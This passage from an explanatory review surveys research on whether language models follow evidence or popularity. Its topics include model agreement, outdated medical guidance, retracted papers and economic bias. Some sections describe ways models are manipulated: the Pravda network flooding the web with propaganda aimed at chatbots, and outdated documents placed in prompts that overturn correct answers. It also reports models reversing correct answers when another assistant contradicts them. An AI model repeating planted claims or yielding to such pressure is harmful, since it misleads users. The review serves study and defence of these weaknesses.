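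Deferring to a specialist can be reasonable. When a model and a specialist disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so switching improves the model's accuracy if the specialist is right more often on questions of that kind. Even if the specialist is right less often, the disagreement should lower the model's confidence. If the model is right 90% of the time, the specialist is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the model's confidence should fall from 90% to about 69%. A test that records only "yes" or "no" can't detect this drop.

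In Tang and Lin's experiment, the researchers made the other assistant contradict every answer, so it was right only when the model was wrong, which was 10% to 17% of the time. Deferring to it could not improve accuracy on average, but the models had no way to know this. The lost accuracy shows the effect of deferring to a "specialist" label that carries no information, and a real specialist would deserve more weight. The models did respond sensibly to stated reliability. Adding that the specialist "may be wrong" cut Claude Sonnet 4's reversals from 7.8% to 1.4%, and mentioning a good track record raised them slightly.

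### Flooding the web

If repetition influences which claims models retrieve and treat as true, someone could repeat a claim on purpose to exploit this. Researchers call this "LLM grooming". The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) attributes over 3.6 million articles in 2024 to the network. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites produce no original content but collect it from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The number of pages therefore adds little evidence for the claims they repeat.

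Audits disagree about whether the Pravda network gets chatbots to repeat its false claims. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 prompts repeatedly to four chatbots. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claims, and 8% cited a Pravda site, mostly without endorsing the claim. The researchers criticized NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for not publishing the full set.

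The largest audit, described in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), supports the lower figure. It covered nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models to 6,000 questions. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions about Kremlin narratives agreed with those narratives, and the share was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) likewise reports that chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

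The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a research organization, got very different results when it tested claims that mainstream outlets had hardly covered. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, which gave 128 answers each, repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of them. That count includes answers that attributed the claim to Russian officials or cast doubt on it. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. Those are about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of all Mistral's. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral gave answers that ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

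These results are compatible if flooding works mainly in *data voids*, topics on which reliable sources have published little. Copied pages may be all that a search finds in a void, whereas on a well-covered topic they are among many pages that could be placed in the prompt. Alyukov and colleagues favour this explanation because almost all of the 34 citations of Pravda sites in their audit came in response to narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets had not reported.

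But their evidence doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity. The narrow prompts also closely matched the wording of Pravda stories, and Wan and colleagues' results suggest that a close match with the question helps a page by itself. An audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which Ridl summarizes, fits the scarcity explanation less well. Questions about NATO and peace talks, which are widely covered, produced far more links to pro-Kremlin outlets than questions about Ukrainian refugees. A data void also doesn't rule out manipulation, since a propagandist could invent a story precisely because nobody else has written about it.

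Blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough to stop a model from agreeing with false claims. In a small test on Claude, GDI excluded 191 such sites from the search. The number of answers for which the search returned those sites fell from 30 of 34 to 1, but the number that agreed with the false claim did not clearly change. The same claims may have reached the model through other pages.

Copied pages can also enter the training text, where blocking a site later has no effect. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each release of the archive contains roughly two billion pages, and developers filter them before training. Llama 3.1 405B could complete an article from the Russian state outlet RT almost word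 for word, and the archive had captured that article at least 17 times. But DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. A model can complete an article without endorsing it, so neither result establishes what the model would answer if a user asked whether the article was true.

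## Medicine and economics, where common views and evidence can be compared

Medical evidence can change within a few years, but texts reporting the earlier findings stay online. For a long time, doctors routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) lists this among several standard recommendations that guidelines later withdrew or narrowed. A model's training text probably still contains more pages with the old advice than with the new. The model should therefore give the old advice if it follows corpus frequency and the new advice if it follows the evidence.

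But a model could give an outdated answer for reasons unrelated to how common the old claim is:

- Its training text may end before the new finding appeared.
- Questions about recent findings may be harder for other reasons, such as more technical detail.
- The reference answer may itself be disputed or wrong.

None of the following studies compared how often the old and new claims appear in training text with the model's stated confidence, so they test only indirectly whether confidence follows popularity.

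### Reviews whose verdict changed

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, built questions from Cochrane reviews, which combine the available studies on a medical question and are often updated. GPT-4o mini turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. The verdict changed between versions for 512 of the 1,535 questions whose review had more than one version. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children, while the 2019 version concluded that they may. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked all 512 questions.

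Eight models then answered from memory. The researchers scored the same answers separately against the old and new verdicts, using the F1 score. For each verdict, this score combines how often the model is right when it gives that verdict with how often it gives that verdict when that verdict is correct.

| Model | Score on old verdicts | Score on new verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 |
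| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 |

Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts better, but most of the gaps are small and all the scores are low. Picking one of the three verdicts at random would score about 33 on either set. Random picks would also give the old verdict a third of the time, and the models gave it 32% to 41% of the time. A tendency to answer "not enough information" could also explain some of the gap, because that was the old verdict for 237 questions and the new one for only 160. The most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite verdict, so many of the old texts didn't contradict the new finding.

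Vladika and colleagues searched Dolma, OLMo's training text, for the title of every review and found that the titles of older reviews generally appeared more often. This suggests that older findings have had more time to spread. But a page that mentions a review could report the old or the new verdict, and an updated review often keeps its title. The researchers also didn't test whether a model was more likely to give the old verdict when the old review was mentioned more often. OLMo 2 was the only model whose training text they could search, and it did better on the new verdicts, contrary to the popularity account.

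The training cutoff explains little of the result, because the models' training text ran into 2023 and most of the new verdicts were older than that. On the full set of 16,501 questions, average scores were already lower for reviews published after 2016 than for any earlier year. The later questions could still have been harder, since the study compared different questions from different years.

### How recent changes differ from old ones

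*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 721 multiple-choice questions about clinical guideline recommendations that had changed. The options were the current recommendation, an outdated one, two wrong ones and "I don't know". All of the models chose the current recommendation more often than the outdated one. GPT-5 chose the current one 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B chose the current one 54% of the time and the outdated one 27% of the time.

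The questions named the year of the guideline, which might have helped the models pick the current version. But when the researchers changed the year to that of the older guideline, accuracy fell to between a quarter and just over half of its previous level. The models therefore recalled current recommendations much better than superseded ones. This counts against the simple explanation that models favor older advice because it has circulated longer. However, the researchers didn't count how often either version appeared in the training text, so the newer advice might have been more common there.

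Accuracy declined gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at each model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text, but they didn't test this. The frequency and cutoff explanations also overlap, because people keep writing about a finding for years, so a model trained soon after a guideline changes will have seen little text about the change.

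Ahmed and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on 33 medical reversals that were settled years before training with its accuracy on 87 more recent ones. GPT-4o scored 100% on the settled reversals and 76% on the recent ones, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% and 87%, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 97% and 61%. The difference was statistically significant for 10 of the 12 models. Because each model is compared with itself, general weakness in medicine can't explain the gap. But the two sets contain different questions, so the recent ones may be harder.

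The near-perfect scores on settled reversals show that models can abandon old advice, but not whether the evidence or the amount of newer text was responsible, because both had years to build up. A better test would use reversals that happened long before the training cutoff but whose old claims are still more common in the training text.

### Updated guidance in the prompt

If the new guidance is in the prompt, an early training cutoff can't explain a model's failure to use it. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,709 changes to medical recommendations. They gave each model the old recommendation and text from the updated guideline, then asked for a current recommendation. GPT-5 judged whether each response recognized the change and whether it fully incorporated it. Qwen3-4B, the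 small model that the researchers studied most closely, recognized 90.8% of the changes but fully incorporated only 58.5%. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0% and fully incorporated 77.9%. Two clinicians who checked 300 responses found a similar gap between recognition and full incorporation.

Incomplete responses often left something out without repeating the old advice. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in only 5.9% of responses. It did so in 10.7% of responses when the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, for instance from "should" to "may", and in 3.0% when the guideline had added something new. This difference was statistically significant, as was the overall association between the type of change and keeping outdated content (P = 0.021). The association between the type of change and the type of error was not significant (P = 0.087).

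The contrast between 10.7% and 3.0% is partly expected, because an addition replaces less old advice that a model could keep. A model could also have copied the old recommendation from the prompt instead of recalling it from training, so the study provides little evidence about corpus frequency. But it does show that a small model sometimes repeats the old strength of a recommendation after reading the new one, and the strength of a recommendation often reflects the quality of the evidence.

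An outdated document can also make a model abandon a correct answer. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. They asked each question without documents, kept only those that the model answered correctly, and asked these again with one document that recommended the old approach. The table shows how often the correct answer became wrong when the prompt called the document "most current" and told the model to follow it over its prior knowledge.

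| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

These figures largely measure how well the models follow instructions, since the prompt told them to trust the document. A fairer version of the medical test gave the models the document and its date, without telling them to follow it or claiming it was current. The outdated document still overturned 37% of Qwen2.5 7B's correct answers and 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Adding the instruction raised these figures to 75% and 66%. In a separate test of a newer model, GPT-5.5, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

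The models were right to follow the documents that were up to date. In medicine, these corrected 97% to 100% of the wrong answers and overturned none of the right ones. The difficulty was in telling which documents still applied. To test this directly, the researchers presented the same old document twice and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. It fell before the reversal in one case and after it in the other. They then compared how often the model gave the old answer:

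gap = rate of old answers while the document was valid − rate after it was superseded

A model that always applied the document correctly would have a gap of 100 percentage points. When the prompt gave only the dates, Qwen2.5 72B had a gap of 12 points and Llama 3.1 70B a gap of 14. Adding a sentence stating when the old advice had stopped applying raised their gaps to 100 and 94 points. The two smaller models improved much less.

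This design holds the question, the evidence and the difficulty constant. Official sources clearly state when each rule ended, so disputed reference answers are unlikely to explain the result. But the design measures how models treat a document they are reading. Each prompt contained one old document, and the researchers did not vary the number of copies or how often the claim had appeared in training.

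### Papers that journals have withdrawn

When a journal retracts a paper, withdrawing it after publication, copies usually remain available elsewhere, often with no mention of the retraction. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched for retracted papers in peS2o, the scientific part of Dolma, and found about 12,200, roughly a third of those searched for. In a checked sample, 79% of the papers had no mention of their retraction anywhere in peS2o, though other parts of Dolma, such as news pages, might mention it.

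A retraction also doesn't prove that a paper's claims are false. Among the matched papers, the retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27%, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%. A plagiarized result may be correct, and a duplicate paper only means the same evidence has been counted twice. An examiner who marked every claim from a retracted paper as false would therefore sometimes be wrong.

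In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues partly allowed for this. They took 61 claims from well-known retracted papers, leaving out papers retracted only for duplication or ethical violations. They asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each claim was true, and it agreed at least partly about two thirds of the time. They also asked it to assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, but some of the retractions came after the model's training cutoff.

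A follow-up study, Thelwall's *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), removed that explanation. It used 161 well-known papers retracted at least nine months before the cutoffs of three open models. When given a paper's title and abstract and asked directly whether it had been retracted, the models answered "no" for 82% to 88% of the papers. Their "yes" answers weren't simply guesses, since they very rarely called an ordinary paper retracted and tended to recognize the same retracted ones. They often explained a "no" by saying that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction.

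Famous retractions attract news coverage, so some of these corrections were probably common in the training text. Thelwall suggests that models may not retain a retraction, or may store it in a way that prompting with the paper's title and abstract doesn't retrieve. The second possibility resembles Negation Neglect, in which models learned a claim without the warnings attached to it. But the study didn't test whether models treated the papers' findings as true, and a model could give a finding low confidence without having stored the retraction.

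Access to a search engine doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI tools five tasks on each of 15 retracted papers, such as listing relevant articles on the topic and explaining why the paper was retracted. ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five tasks correctly for 8 papers. Three tools designed for research never completed all five correctly for any paper. The results may also depend heavily on the tool. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, which used 93 questions about retracted stem-cell papers, ChatGPT based its answers on retracted papers 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times, and DeepSeek did so once.

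Gracia came closest to testing whether errors in a training set influence a model's answers. The test used official corrections to European Union laws, where there is little dispute about which version applies. In one legal training set, 95.5% of the passages that could be checked still had the original error. Gracia compared a model before and after training on a collection that included this text. If the model had learned the errors from the text, it should have rated the uncorrected passage as more probable than the corrected one more often after training. It did so for 54.6% of 1,602 pairs before training and 53.0% after, which was not a significant difference. Gracia had predicted a rise of at least five percentage points. The models were small and fill in missing words, so the result may not carry over to current assistants, but it is a reason not to assume that an error in the training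 text will reappear in the answers.

Chat models seemed unable to tell the two versions of these laws apart. When shown both without labels, five models chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, close to chance. When the prompt included each passage's date and labeled the official correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time.

### When economic theories predict opposite results

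Economists often disagree about what a policy will do. For example, someone who trusts markets might expect a higher minimum wage to reduce employment because it makes workers more expensive, while someone who favours government action might expect employment not to fall because workers have more to spend. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, tested 20 models on questions of this kind and used results from leading economics and finance journals as the answers.

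The study started with 10,490 published findings about whether one thing raises or lowers another. Four language models, which weren't told the results, judged what a pro-government and a pro-market economist would each expect. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings. The published result matched one side's prediction in 878 of these, the pro-government one in 507 and the pro-market one in 371. The models being tested read a description of the setting and predicted the effect.

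| Models | Accuracy when the result was pro-government | Accuracy when the result was pro-market | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 closed models | 72.5% | 64.1% | 8.5 points |
| 7 open models | 66.1% | 51.9% | 14.2 points |

Of the 20 models, 17 were more accurate when the published result favoured the pro-government view. The exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, had small gaps in the other direction. The gap varied by subject, from 20.2 points in healthcare to 1.0 in trade.

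Harder pro-market questions don't seem to explain the result. When the researchers matched questions by subject and difficulty, the average gap across all 20 models fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points. However, the difficulty ratings came from GPT-5 mini, so the matching would miss any difficulty that those ratings didn't reflect.

The gap could arise even if the models lean no further than the published research does. Pro-government results made up 57.7% of the 878 findings. A model that guessed at random, predicting the pro-government result 57.7% of the time, would be right on 57.7% of the pro-government findings and 42.3% of the pro-market ones, a gap of more than 15 points. The real models were close to this balance, with 59.5% of the predictions that matched either side being pro-government. Errors in the pro-government direction outnumbered errors in the other direction by only 2.3%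 of all errors among closed models, and by 7.3% among open models.

Relying on that balance is reasonable if it reflects how the economy works. But Lee and colleagues warn that the balance may also reflect which questions economists study and which results journals publish. Each answer is an estimate from one paper in one setting, so another good study could find the opposite. Many of these papers may also have been in the models' training data, so a high score wouldn't show that the models had weighed the evidence.

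The researchers didn't count pro-government and pro-market claims in any training text, so the study doesn't show which view is more common there. Some of the lean seems to come from pretraining, because the gap was already 11.5 points for Qwen3 14B and 9.9 points for Qwen3 8B before post-training. After post-training, the gaps were 16.4 and 20.3 points. Pretraining text includes both academic papers and popular commentary, and these results can't separate their effects.

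In a small test of GPT-4o, Lee and colleagues also measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. On questions with a pro-government result, confidence averaged 0.71 when the prompt included an example with a pro-market result and 0.64 when the example was pro-government. Accuracy was slightly lower after the pro-market example, at 43.7% compared with 45.5%. The two conditions used different questions, which could account for the difference.

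## Whether agreement among models reveals the truth

Someone who doubts a model's answer can ask the same model again or ask several others. Condorcet's theorem shows that agreement among many voters is strong evidence when their errors are independent. But repeated answers from one model come from the same training, and different developers train their models on much of the same text.

### Counting and weighting votes

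*Majority voting* takes the most common answer, and works well when wrong answers differ from one another. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that majority voting over repeated answers from one model typically improves accuracy by 5% to 20% on reasoning benchmarks, such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Correct solutions to a problem all end in the same number, while mistakes can lead to many different ones. Even if the model is right only 40% of the time, the right answer will usually win if no single wrong answer is nearly as common.

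A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so all the wrong replies agree. If a model wrongly answers yes 70% of the time when asked whether knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, a majority vote among its replies will nearly always be yes, because voting makes the answers more consistent without adding any information.

*Confidence weighting* counts each vote in proportion to the voter's stated confidence. A correct minority can then win only if it is much more confident than the majority.

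### The surprisingly popular rule

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a rule that can find the right answer even when most voters are wrong. Each voter gives an answer and predicts how everyone will vote. The rule picks the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than the voters predicted on average.

Their main example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people know only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state. Suppose that 70 of 100 people vote "yes" and predict that 90% of the votes will be "yes". The other 30 know about Harrisburg and vote "no", but they expect most people to get it wrong, so they predict 70% "yes". (These numbers are invented.) The average prediction for "yes" is

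(70 × 90% + 30 × 70%) / 100 = 84%

"Yes" gets 70% of the votes, less than the predicted 84%, and "no" gets 30%, more than the predicted 16%. The rule therefore picks "no". Weighting votes by confidence would fail here. Voters who choose the likelier of two answers are at least 50% confident in it, so a "no" vote can count at most twice as much as a "yes" vote. Even at double weight, the 30% who vote "no" would count for less than the 70% who vote "yes".

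The rule works here because some voters know the truth and foresee the majority's error. Prelec and colleagues prove that it always selects the best answer in light of the available evidence if the voters are ideal. Ideal voters start from the same background knowledge, receive some private evidence and update correctly on it. No rule that uses only votes and confidence can guarantee this, even with ideal voters. To prove that, they constructed two questions with identical votes and confidence but opposite answers:

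| | Philadelphia | Columbia, South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting "yes, it is the capital" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction for "yes" | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

In tests with people, on 490 questions and judgments, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. In one test, art professionals judged whether works were worth more than $30,000. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of being right, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and majority voting in effect counted this shared knowledge again with every vote.

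The rule needs no answer key, and Prelec and colleagues suggest using it for historical and legal disputes. But people can know they are in the minority and still be wrong. Suppose 90% of voters say that astronauts landed on the Moon and predict 97% agreement, while 10% say the landing was a hoax and predict that 80% will disagree with them. The average prediction for "hoax" is then about 5%. Because "hoax" gets 10% of the vote, more than predicted, the rule picks it. The proof excludes this case by assuming that all voters interpret their evidence correctly, but on a contested question people often disagree about how to interpret the evidence.

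### Five rules tested on five models

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether such rules make language models more accurate. Besides the three rules above, they tried taking the most confident reply and weighting votes by predicted popularity. They drew 25 samples per question at each of two randomness settings from five open models in the Gemma, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard academic questions, BoolQ (factual yes-or-no questions), Com2Sense (questions about whether a scenario makes sense), and a set of questions about events after the models' training.

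The table shows the models' average accuracy at the more random setting when each model's answer is chosen by a vote among only its own samples. The Com2Sense average excludes the smallest model.

| Rule | HLE | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Future events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single reply | 19.7% | 72.0% | 63.7% | 50.7% |
| Majority vote | 18.9% | 73.6% | 46.4% | 50.1% |
| Most confident reply | 15.6% | 71.8% | 48.1% | 52.5% |
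| Confidence-weighted vote | 15.6% | 73.8% | 46.1% | 50.5% |
| Vote weighted by predicted popularity | 18.8% | 71.9% | 44.2% | 49.1% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | 19.3% | 74.0% | 49.7% | 50.5% |

No rule gave a consistent gain, and neither did polling several models together. On future events, the models were close to guessing, so they had little knowledge for any rule to extract. The surprisingly popular rule has another problem when all the votes come from one model, because there is no separate group of voters who know the answer and expect the others to get it wrong.

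The large drops on Com2Sense look more like a scoring fault than an effect of voting. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 65.0% per reply but only 41.2% by majority vote. For both figures to be correct, at least 40% of its replies, on average, must have been right on the questions the vote got wrong. Votes that close should often change in a new batch of samples, but the models' most common answers on Com2Sense changed between the two settings in only 1.5% of cases.

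The study used 35 HLE questions and 100 from each of the other sets, so it could also have missed modest gains. The margin of error for one model on BoolQ is about nine percentage points either way. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues, a study with 50 questions and 30 voters detected the advantage of their rule only 40% of the time. The version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a new title, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. Its summary is also more cautious and says that polling "usually" doesn't make answers more truthful.

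The models also rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and predicted what percentage of language models would give each answer. Their confidence followed the agreement they expected nearly as closely as it followed accuracy. This fits the idea that confidence follows popularity, but easy questions would produce some of the same pattern, since models tend to be right, confident and in agreement on them. Agreement also stayed high on questions where confidence was low, so the confidence ratings contained some information that a count of votes would miss.

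Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models predict one another's answers much better than they judge their own correctness. If models usually agree, each can predict the others well by assuming that they will answer as it does, without any special insight into them.

The researchers attribute the failure of polling to correlated errors. Two models that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question must give the same answer, so the correlation depends on how often they are wrong on the same questions. To test for correlation without shared knowledge, the researchers showed models random strings of characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. Several pairs of models still made correlated choices, perhaps because a letter in the string pushed both toward the same option. This shows that models share biases that don't depend on knowledge, but the experiment doesn't measure how many of their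 shared factual errors come from such biases.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

Accuracy in the study was 5.7% on the HLE questions, where tossing a coin would score about 50%. There were only 35 questions, so 5.7% means two right answers, and a third would have raised accuracy to 8.6%.

HLE includes only candidate questions that leading models did badly on. This selection alone could produce scores far below 50%. Suppose a model guesses on 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 500 wrong, and an examiner keeps only those 500. A second model that guesses independently will get about half of them right. But if the second model gives the same answer as the first 90% of the time, it will get only 10% of them right, even though it would have scored 50% on the original 1,000.

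The low score is therefore good evidence that models from different developers share errors, but it doesn't show that agreement among models is usually a sign of error.

Selection can also turn the surprisingly popular rule against the truth. Imagine 400 obscure questions on which models always predict that 70% of models will say "yes". The actual share is 90% on half of them and 50% on the other half, whatever the truth is. An examiner asks one model all 400 questions and keeps those it gets wrong:

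| Share saying "yes" | Correct answer | Questions | Questions kept | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 100 | 10 | Yes |
| 90% | No | 100 | 90 | Yes |
| 50% | Yes | 100 | 50 | No |
| 50% | No | 100 | 50 | No |

The rule is right on 200 of the original 400 questions, but on only 60 of the 200 that the examiner kept. Reversing it would therefore score 70% on the kept questions but no better than chance on the full set. Similar selection could explain the 80% that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report for the reversed rule on their HLE questions. In an appendix, they instead say that the rule yields large gains on HLE, but the single-model results show none.

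### Surprisingly likely answers

A similar idea appeared to work on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, didn't ask models to predict any votes. For each possible answer, the method compares its probability after the question with its probability after a bare question mark:

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | "?")

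For example, one question asks what fruit Adam and Eve ate according to the Bible, which doesn't specify it. Suppose a model gives "an apple" a probability of 2% after the question and 0.01% after the question mark alone, for a score of 200, and gives "the Bible does not specify" 1% and 0.001%, for a score of 1,000. The second answer is less likely but scores higher because the question raises its probability more.

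Choosing the answer with the highest score instead of the most probable one raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 34% to 58%, and that of the much older GPT-2 XL from 36% to 52%. Much of the gain for the Llama models may come from correcting for answer length. Each extra word lowers an answer's probability, and dividing by the probability after the question mark reduces this penalty. Adjusting only for length raised Llama 2 7B to 54%, but it didn't help GPT-2 XL, so length can't explain the whole effect.

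TruthfulQA also contains questions chosen or written because models were expected to get them wrong, and Goel warns that flipping a model's answers can score well on such a test. The method did more than flip answers, since for Llama 2 7B it corrected 313 wrong answers and spoiled 120 correct ones but left another 161 correct. It also did no serious harm on two ordinary benchmarks, and it raised the same model's accuracy from 82% to 83% on one and from 77% to 82% on the other.

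It did badly in some categories. On questions about misinformation, Llama 2 7B's score fell from 75% to 8%. The reference answer to these questions is often "I have no comment", which fits almost any question, so it gains little from being paired with a particular one.

Goel's method and the surprisingly popular rule both discount an expected answer, but they define "expected" differently. Goel's method discounts answers that are common regardless of the question. It would correct a model that named Amsterdam as the seat of the Dutch government because Amsterdam is more famous than The Hague. But it wouldn't remove a misconception that people often state in reply to the question itself, because those statements raise the probability in the numerator. For the same reason, it wouldn't remove the corpus consensus on a contested question.

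### When pooling reduced error

Pooling has worked better in studies of numerical estimates. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight estimation problems, such as rough calculations of large quantities. Combining answers, whether from one model or all three, reduced the average error by up to 37 percentage points compared with a typical single answer.

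Some estimates of a number are too high and others too low, so averaging them can cancel some of the error. If the true value is 100 and two estimates are 60 and 150, they are off by 40 and 50, but their average, 105, is off by only 5. The error of an average is never larger than the average error of the estimates, so averaging almost always improves on a typical answer at least a little. If both estimates are too high, though, averaging doesn't help.

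In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of events on a prediction market. On the 94 questions settled after all the models' training cutoffs, a plain average of their probabilities had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A statistical model that learned how much weight to give each language model scored 0.241, and a small neural network scored 0.264.

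Forecasting 50% on every question would achieve seven eighths of the large improvement from 0.313 to 0.241, so much of the benefit may come from making the forecasts less extreme. The weights depended more on how independent a model's errors were than on its accuracy. Nine of the 15 models got negative weights, so a higher probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast. Douven learned these weights from the known outcomes of 160 earlier questions, and contested questions don't have known outcomes.

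Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, proposed a way to weight models without an answer key. They first prove that if models err independently, the best weight for a model with accuracy a on questions with K options is

weight = log[(K − 1)a / (1 − a)]

On yes-or-no questions, one model that is right 90% of the time outweighs five that are right 60% of the time. The researchers estimate each model's accuracy from how the models' answers agree. With four strong models, weighting the votes by these estimates raised accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, from 89.3% by majority vote to 90.4%, though the best single model scored 91.0%. On questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, the weighted vote was right 24.8% of the time and the majority vote 17.2%. Selecting questions that models got wrong makes low scores likely, as it does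 with HLE.

Estimating accuracy from agreement is risky on contested questions. One version of the method estimates a model's accuracy by how often it matches the group's combined answer. If most of the models have learned the same popular error, a model that avoids it will look less accurate and lose influence.

In the same study's simulations, the surprisingly popular rule answered 79.9% of two-option questions correctly, compared with 85.1% for majority voting. Ai and colleagues argue that the rule has less to correct in language models because their systematic biases are weaker than those of human crowds. But the simulated models made their errors independently, so the simulations couldn't show what happens when models share a misconception.

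Pooling models' answers helps most when their errors scatter or cancel, as they often do in arithmetic and numerical estimates. Giving some models more weight helps if they are known to be more reliable or to make different mistakes. Neither condition is likely to hold if several models attribute both epics to Homer because they were trained on the same schoolbooks. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, a hundred models would count as only about two independent ones, and no method of choosing among their answers could produce the correct one if all of them were wrong.

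### A model's own view and its guess about other people's

A model's prediction of popular opinion is useful for finding the truth only if it can differ from the model's own answer. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 35 models, in separate chats, whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements and whether most other people would. The statements ranged from "A ball is round" to political claims and aphorisms. The two answers differed only about 10% of the time, mostly on aphorisms. For example, Claude 3 Opus disagreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree.

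The researchers had also asked 2,046 people both questions, so they could check the predictions. Of the 21 people who rated that aphorism, 12 agreed with it.

Such examples show that models can distinguish their own view from the popular one. The matching answers in the other 90% of cases don't show that models copy popular opinion, because a careful judge would also answer both questions the same way when the truth is obvious, as with the shape of a ball. Even on less obvious statements, a model could be basing its estimate of other people's views on its own, or both answers could come from the same training text. Nguyen and colleagues assume that models are more likely to accept statements that people endorse more often in the training data, but didn't test this.

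The yes-or-no format can also hide a difference, because a model that gives "yes" a probability of 95% for its own view and 60% for other people's has answered "yes" both times. The most informative statements would be ones that most people believe and the evidence contradicts, or that most people reject and the evidence supports. If a model had learned the evidence and still gave the popular answer both for its own view and for other people's, this would suggest that popularity influenced its own view. Most statements in this collection can't test this, because they are either plainly true or matters of opinion.

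## Testing whether confidence responds to evidence or to repetition

People tend to repeat well-supported claims more often, so it is hard to tell from real claims whether a model's confidence follows popularity or evidence. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a claim, which the model can't have seen in training, and choosing how much evidence supports it and how many texts repeat it.

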